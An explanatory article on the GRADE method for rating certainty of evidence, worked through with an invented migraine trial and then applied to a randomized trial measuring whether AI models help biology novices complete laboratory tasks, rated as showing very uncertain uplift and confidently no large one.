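# Randomized human trials of AI uplift, persuasion and productivity, rated with GRADE

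## How GRADE rates the certainty of evidence from randomized trials

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign people by chance to receive an intervention or not, then compare the two groups' outcomes. Medical researchers use such trials to test whether drugs work. In recent years, researchers have also used them to measure how artificial intelligence affects its users, including whether it helps novices with biology tasks, whether talking to it changes people's minds, and whether it makes experienced software developers faster. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is the method that writers of medical guidelines most often use to rate how far readers can trust a trial's findings.

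GRADE began in 2000 as an informal collaboration among people unhappy with the grading systems then used in health care. More than 120 organizations in over 20 countries have endorsed or now use it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. The group's *GRADE Book* is the full official description. Core GRADE, a shorter version limited to what a comparison of two options requires, appeared in 2025 as seven articles in the medical journal *BMJ*. Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and other GRADE methodologists wrote it independently, without the Working Group's formal endorsement.

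### What a trial measures

In an invented example, a company has developed a pill to prevent migraine. Researchers recruit 1,000 adults who have frequent attacks, and a computer randomly assigns 500 to take the pill for a year and 500 to continue their usual care. The usual-care group is the control group, and usual care is the comparator, meaning what the researchers compare the pill with. Every participant keeps a diary in the last month of the year, and 150 people (30%) in the pill group record at least one severe attack, compared with 200 (40%) in the control group.

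Random assignment matters because people who seek out a new drug differ from people who don't. They may be sicker, richer or more confident that drugs work. Randomization spreads these differences, including unmeasured ones, roughly evenly between large groups, but less reliably between small ones. The researchers also have to hide the next assignment from whoever enrols participants, since a doctor who can see that the next participant will be in the control group may hold back a patient she is worried about.

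Two numbers summarize the result. The risk ratio is the risk in the pill group divided by the risk in the control group, here 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75; a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The risk difference is the gap between the two risks, here 10 percentage points. The ratio alone can mislead. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a drug that halves a risk may lower it from 2% to 1% or from 40% to 20%. Core GRADE users therefore judge whether an effect is important by the risk difference.

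A different draw of 1,000 volunteers would have given somewhat different figures. The 95% confidence interval reflects this chance variation. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. For the migraine pill, the interval runs from about a 4 to a 16 percentage point reduction in the share of people with a severe attack, or from 0.63 to 0.89 as a risk ratio. The interval accounts only for chance, so a badly designed trial with many participants can produce a very narrow interval around a wrong answer.

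Suppose that 100 of the 500 people in the pill group stopped taking the pill after a few weeks but kept their diaries, and that 45 of those 100 had a severe attack. If an analyst drops them, 105 of the remaining 400 people had a severe attack, or 26%, and the pill's advantage grows from 10 points to nearly 14. But the people who quit were probably not a random sample. They may have quit because the pill wasn't helping them, and the control group still includes people like them. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they complied. The result therefore describes the effect of assigning people to the pill, which is weaker than the effect of taking it every day.

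Blinding means keeping people from knowing which participants are in which group. Trialists usually blind participants with a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the real one. They can also blind the doctors and nurses who provide care, the data collectors, the assessors who decide whether an outcome has occurred, and the statistical analysts. Each of these people can bias the result in a different way, so careful reviewers consider them one at a time. In the migraine trial, the control group received no placebo, so every participant knew which group they were in.

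### From the question to a starting level

A GRADE rating begins with a question that specifies the population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO). *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) gives detailed guidance on PICO questions. In the invented trial, these elements are adults with frequent migraine, a year on the pill, usual care, and a severe attack in the final month.

Reviewers next list the outcomes that matter for the decision, both benefits and harms, and rate the evidence for each one separately, because it may be far better for one outcome than for another, even within the same trial. For example, researchers may trace every death but lose half the questionnaires on quality of life. When a guideline needs one rating across outcomes, it usually takes the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*.

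For each outcome, reviewers rate all the eligible trials together as one body of evidence. They usually combine the trials' results by meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average. If only one trial exists, reviewers follow the same procedure, but they have little basis for judging whether results agree or whether other results are missing.

GRADE rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Evidence from studies without random assignment usually starts at low, because the groups may have differed from the outset in ways that statistical adjustment cannot correct. Some guidance, such as the Australian NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, starts both kinds at high. Reviewers who do this can lower the rating later for the lack of randomization, and Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, expect both approaches to produce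 the same final rating.

Reviewers write that a treatment improves an outcome when certainty is high, likely improves it when certainty is moderate, and may improve it when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, they write that they are very uncertain whether there is a benefit. They can lower a rating from its starting level for five reasons: risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias. They can also raise the rating of a non-randomized study, mainly when the effect is large (a risk ratio above 2 or below 0.5) or when larger doses have larger effects.

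### The target of certainty

A GRADE rating must apply to an exact claim, called the target of certainty. The GRADE Working Group defines certainty as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a particular threshold or within a particular range. *GRADE Certainty Ratings*, by Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, dates this definition to 2017.

Core GRADE users choose between two thresholds. One is the null, the point of no effect, and the claim is then that the treatment has some effect. The other is the minimal important difference, the smallest change in an outcome that patients would regard as important. With this threshold, the claim depends on the point estimate, which is the best single estimate of the effect from the data. If the point estimate lies beyond the minimal important difference, the claim is "there is an important effect". If it falls short, the claim is "there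 is little or no effect". The reviewer then rates the certainty of the claim.

Guyatt and colleagues show the consequences with a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia. The pooled trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the question is whether the drugs prevent any deaths, reviewers have no reason to rate the evidence down for imprecision, because the whole interval lies on the side of benefit. If the smallest important difference is 10 deaths per 1,000, they do have a reason, because the interval includes smaller reductions. With a threshold of 5, they again have none. If the evidence has no other defect, its certainty is therefore high for "corticosteroids reduce deaths" and moderate for "corticosteroids reduce deaths by at least 10 in 1,000".

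Neither rating is more correct, because they answer different questions. Choosing 10 or 5 as the threshold is a value judgement that cannot be derived from the data. Guyatt and colleagues want those values to come from the patients or members of the public whom the decision affects. If reviewers don't state the threshold, readers can't tell what claim the grade applies to.

When reviewers use the null as the threshold and the point estimate is almost zero, rating their certainty in a benefit makes little sense. Marking the result down merely because its interval crosses zero would penalize a precise finding of no difference. Zeng, Hultcrantz and Tovey (2025) propose that reviewers instead rate their certainty that there is little or no effect, and Core GRADE has adopted that approach. A narrow interval around zero can then earn a high rating.

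### Risk of bias, and when blinding matters

Bias, in this vocabulary, is a systematic departure from the true effect, the kind that would remain if the trial were ten times larger. Reviewers look for the design flaws that could cause it. The tool that Cochrane, the international organization behind many systematic reviews in health care, recommends for the job is RoB 2. Reviewers apply it to a single result and not to a trial as a whole, as Cochrane's *RoB 2.0 guidance 2019* (2019) explains. Its five domains are:

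- The randomization process. Did chance really form the groups, and could staff foresee the next assignment?
- Deviations from the intended interventions. Doctors may have given one group extra treatment, or some of the control group may have got hold of the pill, which trialists call contamination.
- Missing outcome data. Loss of participants after random assignment, or attrition, does most harm when the people who vanish differ from those who stay. The two groups in the migraine trial are 50 severe cases apart, so if 60 pill-takers had disappeared with their diaries, their unrecorded attacks could wipe out the whole difference.
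- Measurement of the outcome. Did the method of measuring, or the person measuring, favour one group?
- Selection of the reported result. Researchers who measured six things or ran six analyses may have published the most flattering.

According to Cochrane's *RoB 2*, the reviewer answers factual questions in each domain, and an algorithm turns the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Even so, Guyatt and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers applying RoB 2 to the same trials often disagreed. Whichever tool they start from, Core GRADE users end by classing each study as low or high risk, and review teams set different thresholds. One review of stomach-bleeding prevention classed a study as high risk if it had a single serious flaw, while a review of antipsychotic drugs and fractures required three. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one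 or two reasonable and anything higher questionable. When there are several trials, the certainty rating drops if the high-risk ones carry most of the weight in the pooled result. When there is only one, the rating depends on that trial's own flaws.

A trial without blinding is not automatically at high risk of bias. *RoB 2*, the 2019 *BMJ* article that introduced Cochrane's revised tool, reports that the earlier version had left users confused on this point. A newer instrument, ROBUST-RCT, splits the assessment into two steps. The reviewer first establishes whether the trialists blinded the participants, and then judges whether a lack of blinding could have distorted the result. In a trial on newborn babies, for example, the participants' beliefs about their treatment are not a concern.

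Knowing which treatment each patient was assigned can bias a trial in two ways. First, it can change what people do during the trial. If doctors know that certain heart-failure patients are not getting the new drug, they may compensate with other potent treatments, which biases the comparison. In multiple sclerosis, few such treatments exist and none has been shown to affect mortality, so the same knowledge would hardly alter a count of deaths. Second, it can change how people measure outcomes. This risk depends on the kind of outcome. An assessor who knows the assignment can still count deaths without error, but the assessor's hopes can influence a judgement of someone's pain.

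Self-reported outcomes are especially hard to protect from bias, because the participant is also the assessor. Someone who knows that she has been taking a promising new pill may remember a bad headache as a moderate one, or may want to please the researchers, and blinding the staff does not prevent either. The migraine diary has this problem. A reviewer would have worried less about the missing placebo if the researchers had counted emergency admissions from hospital records instead. DistillerSR's *Tool to Assess Risk of Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2021), a checklist for reviewers, has a category for trials without blinding whose outcome was unlikely to be affected by the lack of blinding.

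Even an objectively measured outcome can be biased if it depends on effort. A runner who knows that the other group got the new shoes may not try as hard, and an accurate stopwatch will record the slower time.

Reviewers should also work out which way a bias would push the result. If it would exaggerate a difference but the trial found none, that finding is more trustworthy than it looked, and the reviewer has no reason to rate down. Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with unblinded trials of the malaria drug primaquine. Clinicians who knew that a patient was taking an extra drug would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms, yet the trials showed no rise in adverse events, so the review team rightly did not rate down.

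### Imprecision

Imprecision is the reason for rating down that relies most directly on numbers. Reviewers lower the rating by one level if the confidence interval crosses the chosen threshold, and usually by two if the interval is so wide that it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a reduced steroid dose for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. They suggest asking whether an honest summary would say that the lower dose "likely" reduces deaths or that it "may". They choose "may", which corresponds to low certainty, so the rating falls by two levels.

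An interval can also clear the threshold and still be unreliable. Suppose a much smaller migraine trial has 30 people in each group, and 6 pill-takers and 15 controls have a severe attack. The risk ratio is 0.40, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.89, so by the usual test the pill works. But that is a 60% cut in risk, which few treatments achieve. Early trials that find very large effects often fail to replicate, and this one is based on only 21 people with attacks. Core GRADE users therefore compare the trial's size with the optimal information size, the number of participants that an ordinary sample-size calculation would require to detect a modest effect, typically a relative reduction of 20% or 25%. Here that is nearly 500 people, and the trial had 60, so they lower the rating even though the interval clears the threshold. They may lower it by two levels, because the upper end of the interval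 is about five times the lower end, and Core GRADE users consider a two-level drop when that ratio is three or more.

For outcomes on a continuous scale, such as hours of work or points on an attitude questionnaire, the rule of thumb is 400 people per group. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, allows reviewers to deduct three levels when a sample is far enough below the optimal size, which lowers the rating of a randomized trial from high to very low in one step.

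### Inconsistency, indirectness and publication bias

Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between trials that address the same question. In a review of corticosteroids for patients in hospital with pneumonia, three trials at low risk of bias, with 1,288 patients, found that the drugs shortened the stay by 1 day. Six trials at high risk of bias, with 359 patients, found a reduction of 4.4 days. The difference in trial quality could explain the disagreement, so the reviewers used only the three better trials and did not rate down for risk of bias or inconsistency. Evidence from a single trial can't be rated down for inconsistency, but it remains unknown whether a second trial would find the same result.

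Indirectness is a mismatch between the question being asked and the question the evidence can answer, whether in population, intervention, comparator or outcome (PICO). Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, count evidence as direct only for the study as the researchers carried it out, which may differ from the study they planned. A reviewer should rate down only where a mismatch would probably change the treatment effect, and most mismatches would not. For example, effects seldom differ much between older and younger patients or between ethnic groups.

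Evidence from a sound trial can become indirect when conditions change. Randomized trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants took over, and the antibodies neutralized them far less well in laboratory tests. The guideline panel concluded that the trials, though as sound as before, now offered only very indirect evidence, and it strongly recommended against the drugs.

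A poorly chosen comparator is another frequent cause of indirectness. Eight trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with 20 mg a day of the older drug haloperidol, well above the recommended dose, which made the newer drugs' side effects look mild. Evidence is also indirect when researchers measure a stand-in for the outcome patients care about. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels if the only evidence about bone fractures came from measures of calcium and phosphate metabolism. Bone density predicts fractures better, so relying on it might lower the rating by only one level.

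Inconsistency and indirectness can look alike, but they differ in what data are available. If some trials enrolled young people and others enrolled old people, reviewers can test whether the effects differ. If every trial enrolled young people, reviewers interested in old people must reason from biology or similar cases, which is less secure.

Publication bias arises when studies stay unpublished because of their results. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as though they were positive. With ten or more trials, reviewers can check whether small studies with disappointing results seem to be missing. With fewer, they rely on circumstantial signs, and the classic one is a set of small, commercially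 sponsored trials. Core GRADE users rate publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and only the second lowers the certainty rating. Clarity Research sees no reason why reviewers could not suspect publication bias when only one study exists.

### The migraine trial, rated

We can now apply all five to the large invented trial and rate three claims. The first is that the pill reduces severe attacks at all. The second is that it reduces them by an important amount; suppose surveyed patients say the smallest worthwhile gain is 5 percentage points. The third is that the pill is better than an older, cheap preventive drug by 5 points or more, which a health ministry wants to know when deciding whether to pay for the pill instead.

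All three claims lose one level for risk of bias. The computer assigned people properly and all 1,000 diaries came back, but participants knew their group and reported their own attacks, which probably biased the results in the pill's favour. The interval of roughly 4 to 16 points excludes zero, so the first claim loses nothing for imprecision, but the claims with a 5-point threshold each lose a level because the interval extends just below 5. Inconsistency does not apply because there is only one trial. The manufacturer paid for the trial, which is a reason to check for publication bias. If the trial register shows no other completed study and the published outcome matches the one in the protocol, the rating is "undetected".

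That leaves indirectness. There is none for the first two claims, since the trial had exactly the population, comparator and outcome in those claims. There is some in the ministry's case, because hardly anyone in the control group was taking the older drug, so the trial could not show how the new pill compares with it. The new pill's advantage over an effective drug would very likely be smaller. The ministry would also treat people over 65, whom the trial excluded, but that alone would not justify a deduction.

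| | Pill reduces severe attacks | Reduces them by 5 points or more | Beats the older drug by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | High | High | High |
| Risk of bias | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Imprecision | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirectness | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certainty | Moderate | Low | Very low |

In GRADE's wording, the pill likely reduces severe attacks and may reduce them by an important amount, but it is very uncertain whether it works better than the older drug. The ministry needs to know about that comparison, although a press release would probably report that the pill likely reduces severe attacks.

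### Two questions for each trial

Guyatt and colleagues describe the same gap in a trial of screening for bowel cancer. Researchers in Norway, Poland and Sweden randomly assigned more than 84,000 people to receive an invitation to a colonoscopy or no invitation. Many of those invited did not go, and in Poland only 33% did. Across everyone invited, the programme lowered the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated a 45% reduction among people who went, or about 6 cases per 1,000, but it had a greater risk of bias because it lost the protection of random assignment. The 18% reduction is direct evidence for a policymaker deciding whether to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a patient deciding whether to have the test.

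Trials of demanding behavioural programmes, by contrast, often recruit unusually committed people and coach them to stick with the programme, so the results may be better than a public programme can achieve. Technology also changes while researchers are still writing up their results. Diabetes guideline writers have struggled with this over continuous glucose monitors, whose sensors once lasted a few days and now last weeks or months. They have sometimes excluded studies of obsolete devices and sometimes kept them but lowered the certainty of the evidence for indirectness.

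The second policy suits AI because excluding every trial of an outdated system would leave very few trials. Each trial in the following sections therefore receives two ratings. The first is for the question as tested, with the trial's own participants, AI tools, comparator and outcome. The second is for the policy question, which usually concerns current AI systems, different people and real-world consequences. When the two ratings differ, the reason is normally indirectness, though a change of threshold can also cause the difference.

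These ratings are original judgements about individual trials, and no guideline panel has endorsed them. The GRADE Working Group expects GRADE tables to be based on systematic reviews or, at minimum, to explain clearly what evidence the raters assessed and how. Ratings of single trials chosen for their prominence meet only that minimum. Raters also face close calls, as with the migraine interval that extended just below 5 points, and another careful reader could rate a trial one level higher or lower. Each rating therefore comes with its target and deductions, so that a reader who rejects a deduction can see what the rating would be without it.

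## The eight-week laboratory trial of biology novices

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biology experts on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI developers and governments feared that such a model could guide an untrained person through laboratory work that people normally learn under supervision. Test scores couldn't show whether this was possible, because someone can receive good written advice and still fail in the laboratory.

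Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, therefore ran a randomized trial of uplift, meaning the gain in performance that people get from access to AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind. Righetti is one of the two senior authors. Over eight weeks, 153 novices tried to complete a series of laboratory tasks, about half with the internet alone and the rest with the internet plus AI. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three central tasks.

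### The participants, the tasks and the tools

The researchers recruited adults around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events, and excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About 81% of participants were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of laboratory experience. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

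The trial had five tasks. The first, micropipetting, was a warm-up in measuring out very small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together model the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task, RNA quantification, was an extension. The virus in the trial was harmless and cannot replicate by itself. For each task, participants received a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no method, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked and work on several tasks at once, but they had to succeed at cell culture before starting virus production. The primary outcome, the main measure the researchers had chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks.

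People in the AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters developers use to block dangerous biology requests, so the trial measured how much unfiltered models could help a novice rather than how much help the public could get.

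The control group could use the internet but not AI. They had search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked AI tools on the study laptops and the network, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. They also blocked email and messaging for both groups so that nobody could ask a human expert for help. Since the AI group had all the same websites, the trial measured only what AI adds to them, which is a harder test for AI than a comparison with no help at all.

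All 153 participants took the same four-hour course on using AI models before learning which group they were in. The course used generic examples and covered skills such as writing prompts, uploading images and spotting invented answers.

### Assignment, blinding and losses

An independent statistician assigned participants using a program that draws on the NIST Randomness Beacon, a public source of random numbers run by a US government institute. The team had registered in advance which numbers the program would use, so outsiders can check that nobody repeated the draw until it gave a convenient result. The program randomized people in the morning and afternoon sessions separately, with an equal chance of either group. It assigned everyone in one batch, and the database hid the list from staff. The groups were similar in age, sex and laboratory experience, but more people in the AI group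 had a bachelor's degree (12 against 3), which could have favoured that group slightly.

Participants knew whether they had AI, but the investigators, the statistician, the analysts and all staff except two coordinators were blind to the assignments. The coordinators collected the participants' samples under coded names and took no part in design, assessment or analysis. Staff mixed the samples from both groups before testing them, and instruments made most of the measurements. These precautions protect the outcome measurement from bias about as well as is possible in a trial of an AI tool.

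Participants knew which group they were in, and this could still have affected how hard they worked. The control group might have lost heart at not having AI, or tried harder to prove they didn't need it. However, ratings of effort and frustration stayed similar in the two groups throughout the study. The groups also worked in separate rooms, so a problem with one room's equipment would have looked like an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues separated the groups for logistical reasons, and the trial had no second site to reveal such a problem.

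Contamination seems to have been light. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 controls said they had used an AI tool during the study, two of them once and two in up to a quarter of the sessions. Of the rest, 65 said they never had and 7 gave no answer. People tend to under-report breaking a rule they agreed to, so the true number may be higher. When Hong and colleagues excluded the four who reported using AI, none of their conclusions changed.

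Attrition was modest and nearly equal in the two groups. The per-protocol set included people who followed the study plan, which generally meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. It excluded 13 of the 77 people in the AI group (17%) and 12 of the 76 controls (16%), leaving 64 in each group. The main, intention-to-treat analysis counted anyone who left early as failing the tasks they hadn't finished. All nine people who completed the core tasks were in the per-protocol set, 4 of 64 in the AI group and 5 of 64 controls.

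### What happened in the laboratory

| Outcome | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
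| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

In these risk ratios, "risk" means the chance of success, so a ratio above 1 favours AI. The AI group did slightly worse on the primary outcome and better on four of the five separate tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1.

Cell culture came closest to showing a clear gain from AI. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its successful participants typically needed three attempts instead of four. In the per-protocol analysis, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded against 62.5% of controls, and the interval for the ratio (1.02 to 1.63) just excludes 1. But that analysis deserves less weight because it leaves out people who stopped attending regularly.

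Because there were so few completions to analyse, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, allowing for differences in people's skill and in task difficulty. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Under the model, the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range and an 85.5% probability of being above 1. The interval's upper end happens to match that of the primary outcome's interval, which is for success at three tasks in a row.

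The most detailed analysis divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, counting starting a task as its first step. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached every step except the final one of molecular cloning. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. These results are weaker evidence than they appear because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so one early lead can show up again at every later step. The researchers had also registered one intermediate milestone per task before the study. On these milestones, the AI group was ahead on three of the four tasks and level on virus production, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

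Chat logs help explain why AI helped more with cell culture than with cloning. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but cloning required them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend particular materials, and they often got these wrong. As a result, the AI group submitted its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the controls, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, and controls became more convinced that it would have helped.

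### Why the trial had too little power

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. It depends on the number of people and also on how many of them succeed. Before the study, the researchers used pilot simulations to estimate success on each core task:

| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Observed, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% |
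| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% |

The assumed gain was therefore 21.6 percentage points. About 75 people per group would give the trial a 90% chance of detecting a gain that large. The researchers aimed for 160 people in total, to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

Hong and colleagues almost exactly reached their target sample size, but the trial still produced too little information because cloning and virus production proved far harder than expected. Participants had to succeed at all three tasks, so the lower-than-expected success rates on these two compounded. Only nine participants completed all three, and two more completions in the AI group would have put it ahead. Given the control group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling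 of the odds of completion (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

Outside forecasters made the same mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone had seen them. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. The median forecast was 12% completion with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The virologists, who knew the most about the tasks, were furthest out, at 30% and 40%. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain.

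### Four decisions that might have affected the result

The researchers used a one-sided test, which checked only whether the AI group did better, not whether it did worse. The primary outcome's P value of 0.759 means that, if AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a result at least this good about 76% of the time. A one-sided test makes it easier to declare a benefit. The P value for cell culture, 0.059, would be roughly twice as large in the two-sided test that medical journals normally expect. The researchers also didn't adjust for testing several tasks. Both choices favoured finding an effect, so they can't explain why the trial didn't find one. The choice of test doesn't change the two-sided 95% interval that GRADE relies on. The researchers registered the one-sided approach in advance, and later switched to a test better suited to small counts before learning who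 was in which group.

The researchers amended three thresholds. On the second day, when few people were passing the micropipetting task, they introduced an easier mark that let participants move on. They also cut the quantity of DNA required for the cloning task to a fifth before anyone had submitted a sample. The third change deserves more suspicion because it came after the study had ended and affected the primary outcome. The researchers cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the registered figure because they had concluded that the small quantities of supplies they had handed out made the original target unrealistic. They were still blind when they made this decision, so they could not have steered it towards either group. Lowering the threshold could only add successes, so the trial would have had at most nine completions under the original rule.

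Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished. They picked it from four candidates because it best predicted data left out of the fitting. The other three gave broadly similar pooled estimates, so the choice of model doesn't explain the result. The decision to pool is a larger concern, because researchers who register one outcome and then turn to a more favourable one can easily mislead themselves, even when they disclose the change, as Hong and colleagues did. The pooled estimate is a reasonable guide to what a larger trial might find, but it can't replace the registered result.

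The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, funded the trial along with Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. AI developers benefit from a finding of little uplift. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and approved publication, and staff at several AI companies helped with the study. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the design or conduct, and they declare no competing interests. Pre-registration, blind analysis and public code leave little room to distort the results afterwards. Industry influence on the design would be harder to detect, for example in how hard the tasks were or how much training people received. But independent specialists who knew the design still forecast that AI would help a great deal, which counts against such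 influence.

### Completions per 1,000 people

GRADE users would convert the risk ratio of 0.79 into a number of people out of 1,000, beginning with the control group.

1. Five completions among 76 controls is about 66 per 1,000.
2. Multiplying 66 by 0.79 gives 52. With AI, then, the best estimate is 14 fewer completions per 1,000.
3. At the lower end of the interval, 66 × 0.24 is about 16, or 50 fewer.
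4. At the upper end, 66 × 2.62 is about 173, or 107 more.

The interval therefore runs from 50 fewer to 107 more completions per 1,000 people. This calculation treats the control group's rate of 66 per 1,000 as exact. Hong and colleagues also report an interval for the difference between the groups that allows for uncertainty in both rates, and it runs from 99 fewer to 69 more. The loss can exceed 66 because the true control rate may well be higher than that. The researchers had planned for a gain equivalent to 216 more completions per 1,000, which is far above the upper end of both intervals.

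### Rating the question as tested

The claim that AI helps at all might rate low in certainty, and the claim that AI adds less than the 21.6 points planned for might rate higher. Neither is rated down for indirectness, because both concern the trial's own participants, models, comparator and primary outcome.

Risk of bias does not lower the rating of either claim. The randomization was sound, the assessors were blind, and the losses were balanced. The flaw most likely to hide an effect is contamination, since some controls used AI, but even a very pessimistic assumption about it changes little. If the four controls who admitted using AI were all among the five who completed the core tasks, excluding them would leave 1 completion among 72 controls (1.4%), and AI's advantage would be just 3.8 percentage points. Publication bias is undetected, since the team registered the trial in advance and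 published a disappointing result.

The remaining domain is imprecision. For the claim that AI helps at all, the threshold is zero, and the interval extends well beyond it on both sides. It includes a loss of three-quarters of completions and a rise to more than two and a half times the control rate. An interval this wide normally lowers the rating by two levels, which would give the expected rating of low.

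Deducting two levels for imprecision is too little, because the trial falls far short of the optimal information size. *Assessing imprecision in Cochrane systematic reviews* gives the usual settings for calculating that size as a 5% false-positive rate, 80% power and, unless the reviewers have a better figure, a 25% relative change. With a starting completion rate of 6.6%, these settings require roughly 4,000 people per group, and this trial had 77 and 76. Core GRADE allows a deduction of three levels when samples are this small relative to the target. GRADE's wording for low certainty would also misdescribe the result, because it would say that AI "may" raise completion when the best estimate is that AI lowers it slightly. Guyatt and colleagues would normally base the claim on the point estimate, which here does not support "AI helps". The rating is therefore very low, and it is very uncertain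 whether AI helped these novices to complete the core tasks.

The second claim is much more secure. Its threshold is 216 more completions per 1,000, and the intervals end well below that, at 69 or 107 more. If AI had raised completion by 21.6 points from the control group's 6.6%, about 22 people in the AI group should have finished, but only four did. A result that low would occur by chance less than once in a million such trials. Detecting a gain that large from such a low starting rate takes only about 50 people per group, so the trial was big enough for this claim, and the certainty is high.

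Some reviewers are stricter. Under the protocol in *Effect of nutrient supplementation on somatic growth*, for a review of nutrition in very small newborns, a result whose confidence interval includes no effect counts as precise only if the interval excludes appreciable benefit and harm and the data reach the optimal information size. A rater who held this trial to the usual 4,000 per group would rate the second claim down one level, to moderate. Either way, the second claim ranks well above the first, so the expected order is right, but the first claim should be rated very low rather than low.

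The high rating depends on the threshold. The rating would stay high if the threshold were lowered to 15 points, the gap between the median forecasts with and without AI. It would not stay high at 6.6 points, an effect that would double a novice's chance of finishing, because both intervals extend slightly or well past that. Active Site's own summary similarly expresses some confidence that there was no large effect but leaves open a modest one.

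Cell culture, rated as a separate outcome, had 136 more successes per 1,000 with AI, with an interval from 18 fewer to 281 more. The certainty that AI helps drops one level, to moderate, because the interval slightly crosses zero. This rating calls for some caution because cell culture stands out partly for having the best result of the five tasks.

### What the trial can tell policymakers

Policymakers want to know whether current AI systems would make untrained people much more likely to succeed at the practical work behind a biological attack. Righetti suggests 15 percentage points as an example of a gain that would matter for policy, so we rate the claim that current AI adds less than 15 points to a novice's chance of success.

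The first mismatch is in the AI, because these tools go out of date within months. Righetti counted four frontier model launches during the trial. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems trained on biological data make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, the weak spot in the cloning task. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

The AI group might have had more uplift if they had used the models better. About 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what is wrong with an experiment. The trial offers little evidence that better use would have helped, because people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. But nobody had more than four hours of training, and someone with a serious purpose and months to practise might do better than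 a paid student.

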